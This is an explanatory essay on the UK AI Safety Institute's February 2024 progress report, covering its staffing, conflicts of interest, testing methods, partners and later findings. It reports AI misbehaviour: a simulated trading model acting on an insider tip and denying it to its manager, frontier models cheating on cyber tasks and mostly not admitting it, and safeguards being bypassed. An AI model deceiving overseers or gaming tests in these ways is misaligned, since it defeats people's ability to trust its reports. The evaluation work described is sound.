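# The UK AI Safety Institute's third progress report, February 2024

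## The report and the taskforce behind it

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. Ministers launched it in November 2023, and it has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. Its first chair, the technology entrepreneur and investor Ian Hogarth, wrote a series of short public progress reports. The third came out on 5 February 2024.

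*AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), a text of about 1,500 words, began with five announcements. Two were the appointments of Geoffrey Irving of Google DeepMind and Chris Summerfield of Oxford University as research directors. The Institute had also taken on 23 technical researchers and wanted a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had published the principles for an international scientific report on AI safety, and it had begun pre-deployment testing, or testing models before their developers release them. Hogarth then looked back at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park the previous November, and turned to recruitment, the longest part of the text. Next he described the plans for testing and reported that the network of partner organisations had doubled to over 20. He ended with the scientific report and the coming summit in South Korea.

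The five announcements differ in importance. The principles had already been public for four days, and the "landmark paper" they were meant to govern did not yet exist. Pre-deployment testing was probably the most important item, but Hogarth did not name any model or company.

He also quoted four leading figures in AI who had welcomed the Institute. Three of the statements, from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft, had appeared at greater length in the UK government's press release of 2 November 2023, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Institute hoped to test models from all three men's companies. They were responding to a plan on the day of its launch, so their statements are not evidence of how well the Institute had worked since.

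GOV.UK, the government's website, files the document under "Independent report". Hogarth came from outside the civil service, but he chaired the body he was describing. GOV.UK gives the same label to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the work of 100 AI experts under an academic chair, so readers can infer little from the label about how independent an author was of the subject.

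Hogarth compared these reports to a start-up's updates in the second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the team that became AISI: "Effective start-ups send regular updates to investors." In such updates, management chooses which measures to report and usually asks for help. All three of these reports invite readers to apply for jobs.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, the body that Hogarth came to chair. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that developers train on very large data sets. Safety was only one of the original aims in the UK government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. Ministers also wanted "sovereign" national capabilities and wide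 adoption of AI across the economy, and they expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They modelled the taskforce on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, a small team with unusual freedom to make decisions quickly.

By June the emphasis had moved towards safety research. Sunak had decided to host a global summit on AI safety, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, dated 18 June 2023, made safety research ahead of that summit a key focus for the coming months. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. He was also an investor in the industry he would now scrutinise for the government. Officials said he had agreed to steps that included selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools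 for them, but did not list the holdings in the announcement.

The taskforce published its first progress report on 7 September 2023 under a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which refers to "frontier" models, those at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Hogarth wrote mainly about building a team from almost nothing, including the first recruits, the first partner organisations and an advisory board. The board combined AI researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, with senior security officials such as Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. He also argued that the team was needed because managing the risks of frontier models takes technical evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or of how well its protections hold. He wanted a neutral third party to develop these evaluations because AI companies would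 otherwise be "marking their own homework".

The second report, on 30 October, covered preparations for the Bletchley summit. Hogarth described new partnerships and the Taskforce's part in setting up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol on which Taskforce researchers could run larger experiments. The team had prepared ten-minute demonstrations for the summit's opening day on four kinds of risk: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth ended by reporting that Sunak had promised, a few days earlier, a permanent institute to continue the work.

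The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Hogarth counted 28 countries, including the EU, as signatories to its declaration on AI risk. On the second day the government turned the Taskforce into AISI. The research team became the core of the new body, and Hogarth and the advisory board stayed on, so when he wrote in February 2024 that "we" had been in operation for almost eight months, he was counting from his own arrival in June. Some of the progress in the third report therefore belongs to the Taskforce. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a later ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that AISI grew out of the commitments made at Bletchley, which leaves out the Taskforce's earlier funding and team.

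The AI Safety Institute (AISI) took over only part of the Taskforce's original mission. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper, left the work on AI in public services and on national capability with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that housed the Taskforce, as ordinary policy work. AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers committed to fund the Institute at the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 level every year to the end of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money.

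They gave it three functions:

- **Evaluations.** The Institute would test advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and effects on society, both alone and with outside partners.
- **Foundational research.** Ministers accepted that there might be fundamental limits to what evaluations could reveal. The Institute would therefore also work on better testing methods, on technical tools for governing AI and on neglected approaches to making systems safer.
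- **Information exchange.** Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI companies tell one another, and they had no clear channel for telling governments. The Institute would set up voluntary channels and might act as a trusted go-between.

Hogarth's February 2024 report was almost entirely about the first function and the hiring it required. He promised to say more about foundational research in the coming months, and did not discuss channels for companies to share information.

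### What the Institute could not do

AISI had no regulatory powers. Ministers wrote in its founding paper that it "is not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation. It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Its evaluations had no pass mark. If its testers found something alarming in an unreleased model, they could tell the developer and warn ministers, but they could not stop its release. Even its access to models depended on promises companies had made to the government.

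AISI, like the Taskforce before it, was part of DSIT. Hogarth had set out the Taskforce's arrangements in a note at the end of the first progress report. DSIT's most senior official was responsible for the Taskforce's spending, which went through the department's accounts and the usual Treasury controls. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. DSIT's ministers answered to Parliament for the Taskforce, so an MP who doubted a figure in one of Hogarth's reports would have had to raise it with the ministers who were promoting the Institute.

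The Institute's name and address have since changed. Peter Kyle, by then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He left bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department. This narrowed the Institute's remit, at least on paper, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first subjects for evaluation. Kyle also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

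In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). This brought the Institute closer to the Prime Minister, but Ball thought the wider reshuffle might have divided AI policy too widely for anyone to keep control of it (*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, 2026).

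The legal position has not changed since 2023. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in November 2026 that AISI still cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The same month, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps they identified in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The government had passed up a chance to fill this gap in May. Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that ministers left a standalone AI bill out of the programme of laws they announced that month.

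### The scientific report and the Seoul summit

Hogarth's text ends with AISI's work abroad. Countries at Bletchley had agreed to a joint review of the science of AI safety. The UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair it, and AISI provided the secretariat. Hogarth reported that the review's advisory panel had met for the first time the week before, with 30 countries, the EU and the UN taking part.

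The principles he listed among his five announcements are the rules for this review. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The panel comments on drafts, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers may not recommend policies. AISI's staff were to convene the panel, advise Bengio on whom to recruit, collate the comments and coordinate the edits.

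This role is formally administrative, but it involves working very closely with the text. Bengio also sat on AISI's advisory board. The government later stated that neither it nor industry had any influence over the content. The published rules support that claim as far as formal authority goes, but they cannot show how the drafting went in practice.

Bengio's group published an interim version in May 2024 and the full report on 29 January 2025, a few weeks late but in time for the next summit, in Paris. The UK agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries found a long-term host for the report.

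By February 2024, AISI staff had already been to Seoul twice that year to prepare for the summit with the South Korean government, and Hogarth promised more news later. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published on the eve of the summit in May, he announced a partnership with Canada's AI safety institute and called for a network of such bodies. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries had set up organisations like AISI by November 2026, often with British help.

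### Kinds of evidence

Most of what Hogarth wrote in February 2024 is the Institute's account of itself, including its counts of staff and partners. Anyone could confirm that a named professor had joined, but only the Institute and its department had the records behind those counts.

Published test work is more reliable evidence, because other researchers can examine the methods and dispute the results. AISI had published none from its own evaluations when the third report came out. It published its first technical post on them in May 2024, and that month it also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use.

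Testimony from companies and parliamentary committees is valuable evidence about access to models because it comes from outside the Institute. But the witnesses had their own interests, and a company that had promised to cooperate had good reason to say it was doing so. Later records can show whether the Institute met a target, such as the 50 to 60 researchers it wanted by the end of 2024. They are weaker evidence of what was already true on 5 February, since a testing programme that was well established by the summer may have barely begun in the winter.

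## Staff, recruitment and leadership: the Institute's own figures

Hogarth measured the Institute's growth mainly by the total number of years its researchers had spent working on frontier AI. In February 2024 he called this total the Institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator. The figures below come from his first four progress reports.

| Date | Combined years of frontier AI experience | Researchers |
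|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | over 50 | not given |
| October 2023 | 150 | not given |
| January 2024 | 168 | 23 (announced in February) |
| May 2024 | not given | over 30 |

The target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024 meant more than doubling the team in eleven months.

The June 2023 figure counted only Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD that April to work for DSIT. The team's total experience grew about seventeenfold in the next 11 weeks and tripled in the seven weeks after that, but rose by only 12% between November and January. The team gained about 14 years of experience a week in the early autumn, and between one and two a week over the winter. Some slowdown was likely after the Bletchley summit, and Hogarth wrote that he had used the period after it to "consolidate and strengthen the team". Some of the 18 years added over the winter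 may not have come from recruitment. If the Institute kept its totals up to date, 23 people who stayed in their jobs would add almost six years every three months.

Other official figures from the same weeks differ a little. In UKTN's news story *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, DSIT put the team at 24 researchers and said it aimed to triple that by the end of the year. That would be 72 people, 12 more than the top of Hogarth's range. On 9 February the AI Safety Institute (2024), in a paper on its approach to evaluations, counted "two dozen researchers" with over 165 years of experience between them. The difference of one researcher hardly matters, since someone may have joined that week or an official may have rounded the number. The gap between the targets matters more to anyone checking later whether the Institute met its goal. Hogarth's range is the fairer test,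 because he published it in the Institute's own progress report.

The experience figure was probably out of date by April. Donelan (2024) wrote to a House of Lords committee, enclosing a government response that gave AISI 30 technical experts and, again, 168 years of experience. The seven additional people should have raised the total, so officials had probably copied the January figure.

### What the measure could show

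Counting years of experience was of some use, because a government can raise a headcount quickly by hiring juniors, and AISI needed people who already knew how companies build and test these models. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged about seven years each, which is a lot in such a young field.

But Hogarth never defined "frontier AI experience", and small choices about what to count can change the total. He credited Irving with eight years in machine learning. Irving wrote later in 2024, in *Why I joined AISI*, that he had worked on AI and machine learning for ten. If Hogarth's total already included Irving, who had not yet started work, even eight years would account for nearly half of the winter's growth.

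The total also counts a part-time professor and a full-time engineer alike, and it doesn't measure how good either is at the job. Two senior people left the team around the time the total went up, but a net figure doesn't show departures. Above all, the total measures the experience the Institute had to work with, and a team with 168 years of it could still have produced no useful tests.

Hogarth's commitment to the measure changed over time. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, he introduced it with a condition: "If this is our metric for state capacity in frontier AI". Seven weeks later, in the Taskforce's second report, he wrote that the team had said it would hold itself accountable to the measure. In May 2024 he gave a headcount but left out experience, without explaining why.

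### Who led it

Hogarth chaired the Institute, and its director, Ollie Ilott, ran it from day to day. Ilott was a civil servant whom Hogarth had recruited from Downing Street in 2023. He had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office there, and before that the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Hogarth wrote almost entirely about researchers in the February report and did not mention Ilott.

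There were to be three research directors:

- **Yarin Gal** had joined in 2023 from Oxford, where he headed a machine learning group. He kept his post there as an associate professor.
- **Geoffrey Irving** had led Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on the safety of very capable future systems. He had earlier led a safety team at OpenAI and co-led a Google Brain team on proving theorems with neural networks. His best-known idea is "debate", in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge a question too hard to settle alone.
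- **Chris Summerfield**, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, had started collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. He was to lead the work on societal impacts.

Hogarth was proudest of hiring Irving. He recalled a potential recruit telling him the previous July that he might get some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving, one of Hogarth's three research directors, had not officially started when Hogarth announced in February 2024 that pre-deployment testing had begun. In his 2026 essay *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he had joined in December 2023 but officially started in April 2024, after family travel and some mathematics of his own.

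The February report names no chief technology officer. Hogarth called Jade Leung a "safety protocols pioneer" but gave her no title. She had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI before joining the Taskforce in October 2023. Hogarth announced her as chief technology officer in May 2024, in the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report. Later accounts sometimes treat her joining and her appointment as one event. Perrigo (2024) wrote in *Jade Leung*, a profile for TIME magazine, that she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become chief technology officer.

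Hogarth announced two departures in the same paragraph as his "core KPI". David Krueger, a Cambridge machine learning researcher, was "returning to his work in academia and advocacy around AI safety" after "a brilliant six months". His departure was probably expected, since the Taskforce had taken him on to help plan its research in the run-up to the summit.

The other departure, Rumman Chowdhury's, is harder to interpret. She had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team and had joined the Institute only in October, to work on safety infrastructure and on evaluating AI's effects on society. Hogarth wrote that the two sides had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating on our shared objectives", and that this was "in part" so that she could concentrate on her other projects. He did not give the other reasons. He also described her as someone "we announced as a Research Director in October",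 although he had not used that title for her in the October progress report.

techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry, more bluntly called Chowdhury's exit a "notable loss" in its *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), published the next day. It set her exit beside the arrivals of Irving and Summerfield and argued that the Institute's reputation would depend on keeping good researchers as well as attracting them. It gave no more explanation for her departure than Hogarth had published. The Institute had lost its specialist in social harms within about three months of announcing her, and its own report named Summerfield to lead that area.

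### Hiring from the companies under test

Many of the people who best understood frontier models worked for the companies whose models AISI wanted to test. Leung came from OpenAI, and Irving had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Three days before Hogarth's report came out, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned about this kind of closeness in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). It described the risk of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the firms it is supposed to oversee, as "real and growing".

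The committee thought capture could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Officials who lack technical knowledge may rely on a small pool of experts from industry and gradually adopt their outlook. Some of the witnesses who raised this concern had interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, warned against a "government-protected cartel" of large AI businesses. But Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, also saw "a very serious danger".

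The peers still wanted the government to hire from industry, and Hogarth had told them closer links were needed. They also asked for safeguards, such as outside critics, teams to challenge policies before ministers adopt them, and better technical training for officials. AISI was not a regulator, so it could not write rules that favoured its researchers' former employers, but it was deciding which risks to test for, and ministers might later base rules on those tests.

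The committee cited Hogarth's investments in AI companies as an example of the problem of financial conflicts. Members found no suggestion of a link between those investments, his appointment and later changes in policy, and they praised him for accepting a financial loss. But they complained that DSIT had set no deadline for confirming that he had dealt with the conflicts, and had told the public too little about how he would do so. They recommended a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

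The government's reply in April covered conflicts of interest in a few lines. Donelan agreed that the integrity of the work needed protecting. According to the reply, everyone joining AISI's research unit had to declare any conflicts, and the department would manage these through a process agreed by its most senior official. Ministers did not take up the six-month deadline.

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and updated in February 2025, supplies much of the missing detail about him. Four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three at prices fixed as of June 2023, when he became chair, so that he could not profit from later events. He kept his Stability AI shares under an arrangement that stops him gaining from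 them personally. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that the department considered out of scope, although it was a Taskforce partner.

Hogarth remained a partner at Plural while he chaired the Institute. He agreed to stay out of the Institute's decisions on companies within its scope, and out of government purchasing decisions where he had a financial interest. The department gave no dates for the sales, so its register does not show whether he would have met the committee's deadline.

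Selling his Anthropic stake cost Hogarth a great deal of money. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," Hogarth told the paper. The register suggests that the department took the chair's personal conflicts of interest seriously. For the researchers' conflicts, the government described only a procedure in its reply to the peers and gave no results.

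The committee also worried about groupthink, which selling shares does not solve. Irving arrived at the Institute with the kind of assumption that concerned the peers. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the technical safety research he cared about fitted better inside an AI company. He changed his mind while working at the Institute. In *Reflections on AISI* he called his earlier view "a bad take", blamed it partly on his "AI lab blinders", and described safety work inside the companies as fairly narrow, with "a dose of groupthink".

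AISI also had a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, regardless of whom it hired. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Irving said, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," and added that this was hard to avoid when companies cooperated voluntarily.

### The team after February 2024

Research Professional News reported that AISI had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, when a Commons committee praised its "impressive and growing" team. If it had kept hiring at the rate implied by the February and April counts, it would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, within Hogarth's range.

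It is unclear whether the Institute met its staffing target. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's November 2024 post for the Institute's anniversary, gives the number of models tested but not the number of staff. TIME gave no headcount in January 2025 either. The Institute had published the target prominently, and the anniversary would have been a natural time to report progress.

The team eventually passed the target. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the whole Institute had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. By that autumn the AI Security Institute said on its website that it had more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The Institute may have grown over the summer, or the newspaper may have used a narrower count.

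The Institute grew despite paying far less than the employers it competed with for staff. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth had written in October 2023. Perrigo reported that Leung took a big pay cut to join. In 2026, according to The New York Times, staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year, and many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

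To reach even that level of pay, the AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salaries of its technical staff. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Institute also took its recruitment problem to the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, in 2024. The market for researchers has reversed the usual order of pay at the top of the Institute. Its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered a salary starting at £230,000, while its *Director AISI* advertisement offered at most £162,500. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judged in November 2026 that the Institute had succeeded in bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries.

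The Institute has found it harder to keep its leaders. Irving, who had become chief scientist, announced in 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons. He planned to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit research organisation while still advising AISI. Leung had divided her time between the Institute and Downing Street since August 2025, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances and became AISI's vice-chair, as announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

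Ilott was still director in November 2024, but by May 2026 Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at GCHQ, was filling the post temporarily. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports that Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026. De Zoete is a technology investor and founder who had advised the government on AI and helped set up the Institute. Nate Burnikell, who had worked at AISI since it began, became chief strategy officer at the same time.

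Of the people who led AISI in the spring of 2024, only Hogarth and Summerfield still held the same posts in the autumn of 2026. Hogarth had stayed past December 2025, the end date given in the department's register. The Institute's website no longer listed Gal among its leaders. Summerfield's fellow research director was now Pawan Mudigonda, another recruit from Google DeepMind.

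## What the Institute was testing, and with whom

AISI's researchers were to test frontier models in four areas. The first was misuse, by which Hogarth meant the extent to which AI makes it easier for people to cause serious harm. He limited this work to chemical and biological capabilities and cyber-attacks. The second was societal impacts, where the Institute would study how AI affects the people who use it, and what they use it for at home and at work. The third was autonomous systems, where it would test whether models acting with little supervision could copy themselves, deceive people or build more powerful models. The fourth was how well developers' safeguards hold up against people trying to get round them.

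Misuse and safeguards are closely linked, because a model that knows a lot of dangerous chemistry is less of a risk if it reliably refuses to share it. Testers need to know both what a model can do and how easily someone could misuse it. AISI accepted that the four areas left out other risks. It chose risks it considered serious and plausible, and that its own staff or a partner knew how to test for.

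### How the tests work

Hogarth did not explain how AISI would test any of this. AISI described four methods in its evaluations paper of 9 February 2024, four days after his report.

The quickest test is an automated question set. Testers put hundreds of questions to a model, software marks the answers, and the testers compare the scores of different models. This covers many topics with little effort and helps them decide where to look more closely. It can show that a model knows a subject, but not that anyone could use that knowledge.

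In red-teaming, experts act as attackers. They follow up leads from the question sets, probing what the model can do and trying to break its safeguards. They may find problems that nobody thought to write a question about. But the results depend on their skill and the time they have, and the model may still have weaknesses they didn't find.

Human uplift studies come closest to measuring the danger directly. As Ilott and Leung later explained, AISI gives typical users, such as novices or computer science students, a potentially harmful task and measures whether AI helps them complete it. AISI compares the AI with existing tools such as web search, because a model that only repeats what anyone can look up adds little risk.

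The fourth method is used to test AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps using tools such as a web browser. Testers give an agent a task and see how far it gets. The result depends partly on the software around the model, so a poor set-up can make a capable model look harmless.

### The early studies

AISI illustrated the paper with studies that it and its partners ran around the time of the Bletchley summit. The models they tested are long out of date, and none of the results came from the pre-deployment testing that Hogarth had just announced.

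In one study, AISI's own researchers put 101 microbiology questions to language models from 2021 to 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% in two years, and AISI expected future models to be much more capable, which later tests confirmed. But AISI gave no score for human microbiologists, so readers could not tell how good 60% was.

For the cyber study, the security company Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into tasks, and its experts judged how well language models did on each one compared with an expert. AISI concluded that there might be a limited number of tasks on which a model could make a novice faster or more capable. It acknowledged that the study had no baseline for how people did without a model, so the conclusion about novices was expert opinion, not a measurement of uplift.

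AISI also compared language models with web search. In many cases, models and search gave users about the same level of information, though the models were sometimes faster. Some models could also coach a user through a problem, which a search engine can't do, but they were often wrong and might leave a novice worse off. AISI gave no figures for this comparison. In separate work with Faculty, it found that users could bypass the safeguards on language models.

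The main study of societal impacts tested career advice. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, then varied their sex and their parents' jobs. They had a language model act as the teenager's friend and recommend a career. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The design was good because it tested for a bias that could affect a real person's earnings. But AISI published figures for only this example, which may have been among the most striking.

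Two partners supplied demonstrations of AI agents. METR, a research organisation that tests what agents can do, told an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted an email, but could not complete the remaining steps.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, built a simulated company with a language model as its stock trader. The researchers told the model that insider trading was illegal, pressured it with messages about possible bankruptcy, and then had a "colleague" pass it an insider tip. It acted on the tip 70% of the time. When its manager asked, it frequently denied having known about the tip. AISI warned that this was a single example and did not show how likely such behaviour was in real use.

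The Institute gave a similar warning about all its summit demonstrations, whose purpose "was not to present robust evaluations research". AISI meant them to show politicians and others what the models of the time could do. It also described its evaluations in general as preliminary. It did not aim to declare any system safe and would publish only some of its results. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate a test. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant outside researchers could not check most of the work.

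### Partners, and the idea of a hub

AISI relied on other organisations for much of this work. It had 11 partners in October 2023. Hogarth said this network had since doubled, and the evaluations paper put the new total at 22. He named three partners: Fuzzy Labs, a machine learning engineering company; Pattern Labs, which worked on AI security; and FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research. They were to help build AISI's tests, but he did not say which tests.

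In the evaluations paper, AISI described work by five more partners: Trail of Bits, Faculty, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which had worked with it on how people might oversee AI agents. The total of 22 partners is hard to interpret because some did much more for AISI than others. Faculty had contracts to test models, while METR had contributed research that was partly complete before the summit.

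Hogarth wanted AISI to be "a hub, galvanising safety work in companies and academia". A few weeks earlier, Buckley (2024) had written for techUK, in *The AI Safety Institute’s Ambitions and Progress Reports*, that AISI was positioning itself as a global hub that would deepen Britain's stake in an important technology.

Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, wanted AISI to rely on others even more. He told The Guardian in February 2024 that it should set testing standards for other governments and companies to follow, "rather than trying to do everything itself". Otherwise, he said, it could end up "red teaming everything" and fall behind. Warner praised the Institute's speed, and as a contractor he knew its work firsthand. He also had a commercial interest, though it is not obvious which approach would have benefited Faculty more. Faculty earned money from AISI's own testing, but it could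 also have sold tests to companies that wanted to meet an official standard.

AISI said in the evaluations paper that it lacked the capacity to assess every released model. It would choose those most likely to be dangerous, judging by rough indicators such as the computing power used to train them and how many people would have access. DSIT replied to Warner that governments had a key role in testing. Warner's proposal was also difficult in practice, because AISI said the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice", and an institute that had run few tests would have had little to base new standards on.

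The Institute has since moved some way towards what Warner wanted. In May 2024 it released Inspect, testing software that can give a model tools, run a long exchange with it and use another model to mark the answers. According to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, Inspect was the first such platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use. Ilott and Leung reported in November 2024 that other governments and some leading developers were using it, and the Institute added dozens of ready-made tests that month.

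Two testers can both use Inspect and ask a model completely different things, so sharing the tool does not give them a common standard. AISI went further in October 2026, when it published technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). A month later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri were still recommending something close to Warner's plan. They wanted AISI to help set requirements for British testing firms and the UK Accreditation Service to certify the firms that met them. This would require a political decision to widen the Institute's remit.

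### The first results, and doubts about them

AISI published its first test results on 20 May 2024. It had tested five publicly available language models, which it identified only by colour. On more than 600 questions in chemistry and biology, most of the models did about as well as human experts, who had web search and up to an hour for each question. The best models solved more than half of a set of 83 hacking puzzles for high school students, but struggled with 12 written for university students. Two models completed between 20% and 40% of the computing tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour. No model completed any of the tasks that could take a person more than four hours. AISI also reported that people could still bypass the models' safeguards.

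This was much better evidence than the February studies provided. The expert scores gave readers something to compare the models with. AISI also wrote ten hacking puzzles of its own, in case the models had seen the published ones in training, and the models did about as well on the new ones. AISI acknowledged a weakness in the marking: the language model that graded many of the science answers disagreed with human markers about which answers were partly right more often than the markers disagreed with one another.

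Three days before these results came out, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, had questioned how much any such test could prove. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of people who worked on evaluations. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) they accepted that evaluations had some value for exploring what models can do, but gave three reasons why they could not show that AI products were safe:

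- Developers can game a test by training a model on its questions, or by choosing which tests to use.
- Small changes to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a result for one version may tell us little about the version that the public uses.
- Safety depends on how and where people use a system. A test of GPT-4, for example, reveals very little about the safety of an app built on it.

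A fuller report that summer reached the same conclusion. It drew on a literature review and interviews with developers, testing companies, academics and civil society groups, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

AISI could partly answer the objection about gaming, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. It largely agreed with its critics about context. It wrote in its May results that users might cause harm in ways its tests could not capture, and that it was studying the direct effects of models on people. The Ada Lovelace Institute called for AISI to go further and test products in use alongside sector regulators, with legal powers to block unsafe products.

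AISI's later work supports the objection about versions. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, describes tests of two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks against company networks. Only the newer version completed both. The researchers concluded that capabilities can jump without the release of a new model.

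Two months later AISI reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most did not disclose the cheating when asked. A high score on such a task may therefore not mean that the model has the skill the task was designed to measure.

### What later tests found

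AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year and more than 30 by the end of 2025. The public saw few of the results. In AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Institute said it had until then shared them mainly within government and with AI companies. It published its first public overview, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. Some of the changes it reported were very large:

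| Type of task | Earlier success rate | Success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |

Models had overtaken experts with PhDs on the Institute's open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. The Institute had also tested a question it raised in February 2024, whether a model helps people more than web search does. It asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for a biology experiment. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan, compared with those who had only the internet. The margin of error was wide, from 2.8 to 7.9, but even 2.8 would be a substantial effect.

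AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. Some developers had made this much harder, at least for requests about biological misuse. Experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier.

AISI's work on societal impacts shifted from bias to influence. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI recruited more than 76,000 participants for a study of political persuasion published in *Science*. Larger models were more persuasive, and some techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In a separate experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet. In a representative UK survey, a third of participants had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year.

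AISI did not name the models in its trends report and withheld details of its most sensitive tests, so outsiders cannot reproduce most of the figures. They can, however, compare some trends with independent work. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results for software tasks implied a doubling every 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than AISI's trend predicted. They succeeded so often on AISI's longest tasks that it could no longer measure their limits properly, and it began building harder tests.

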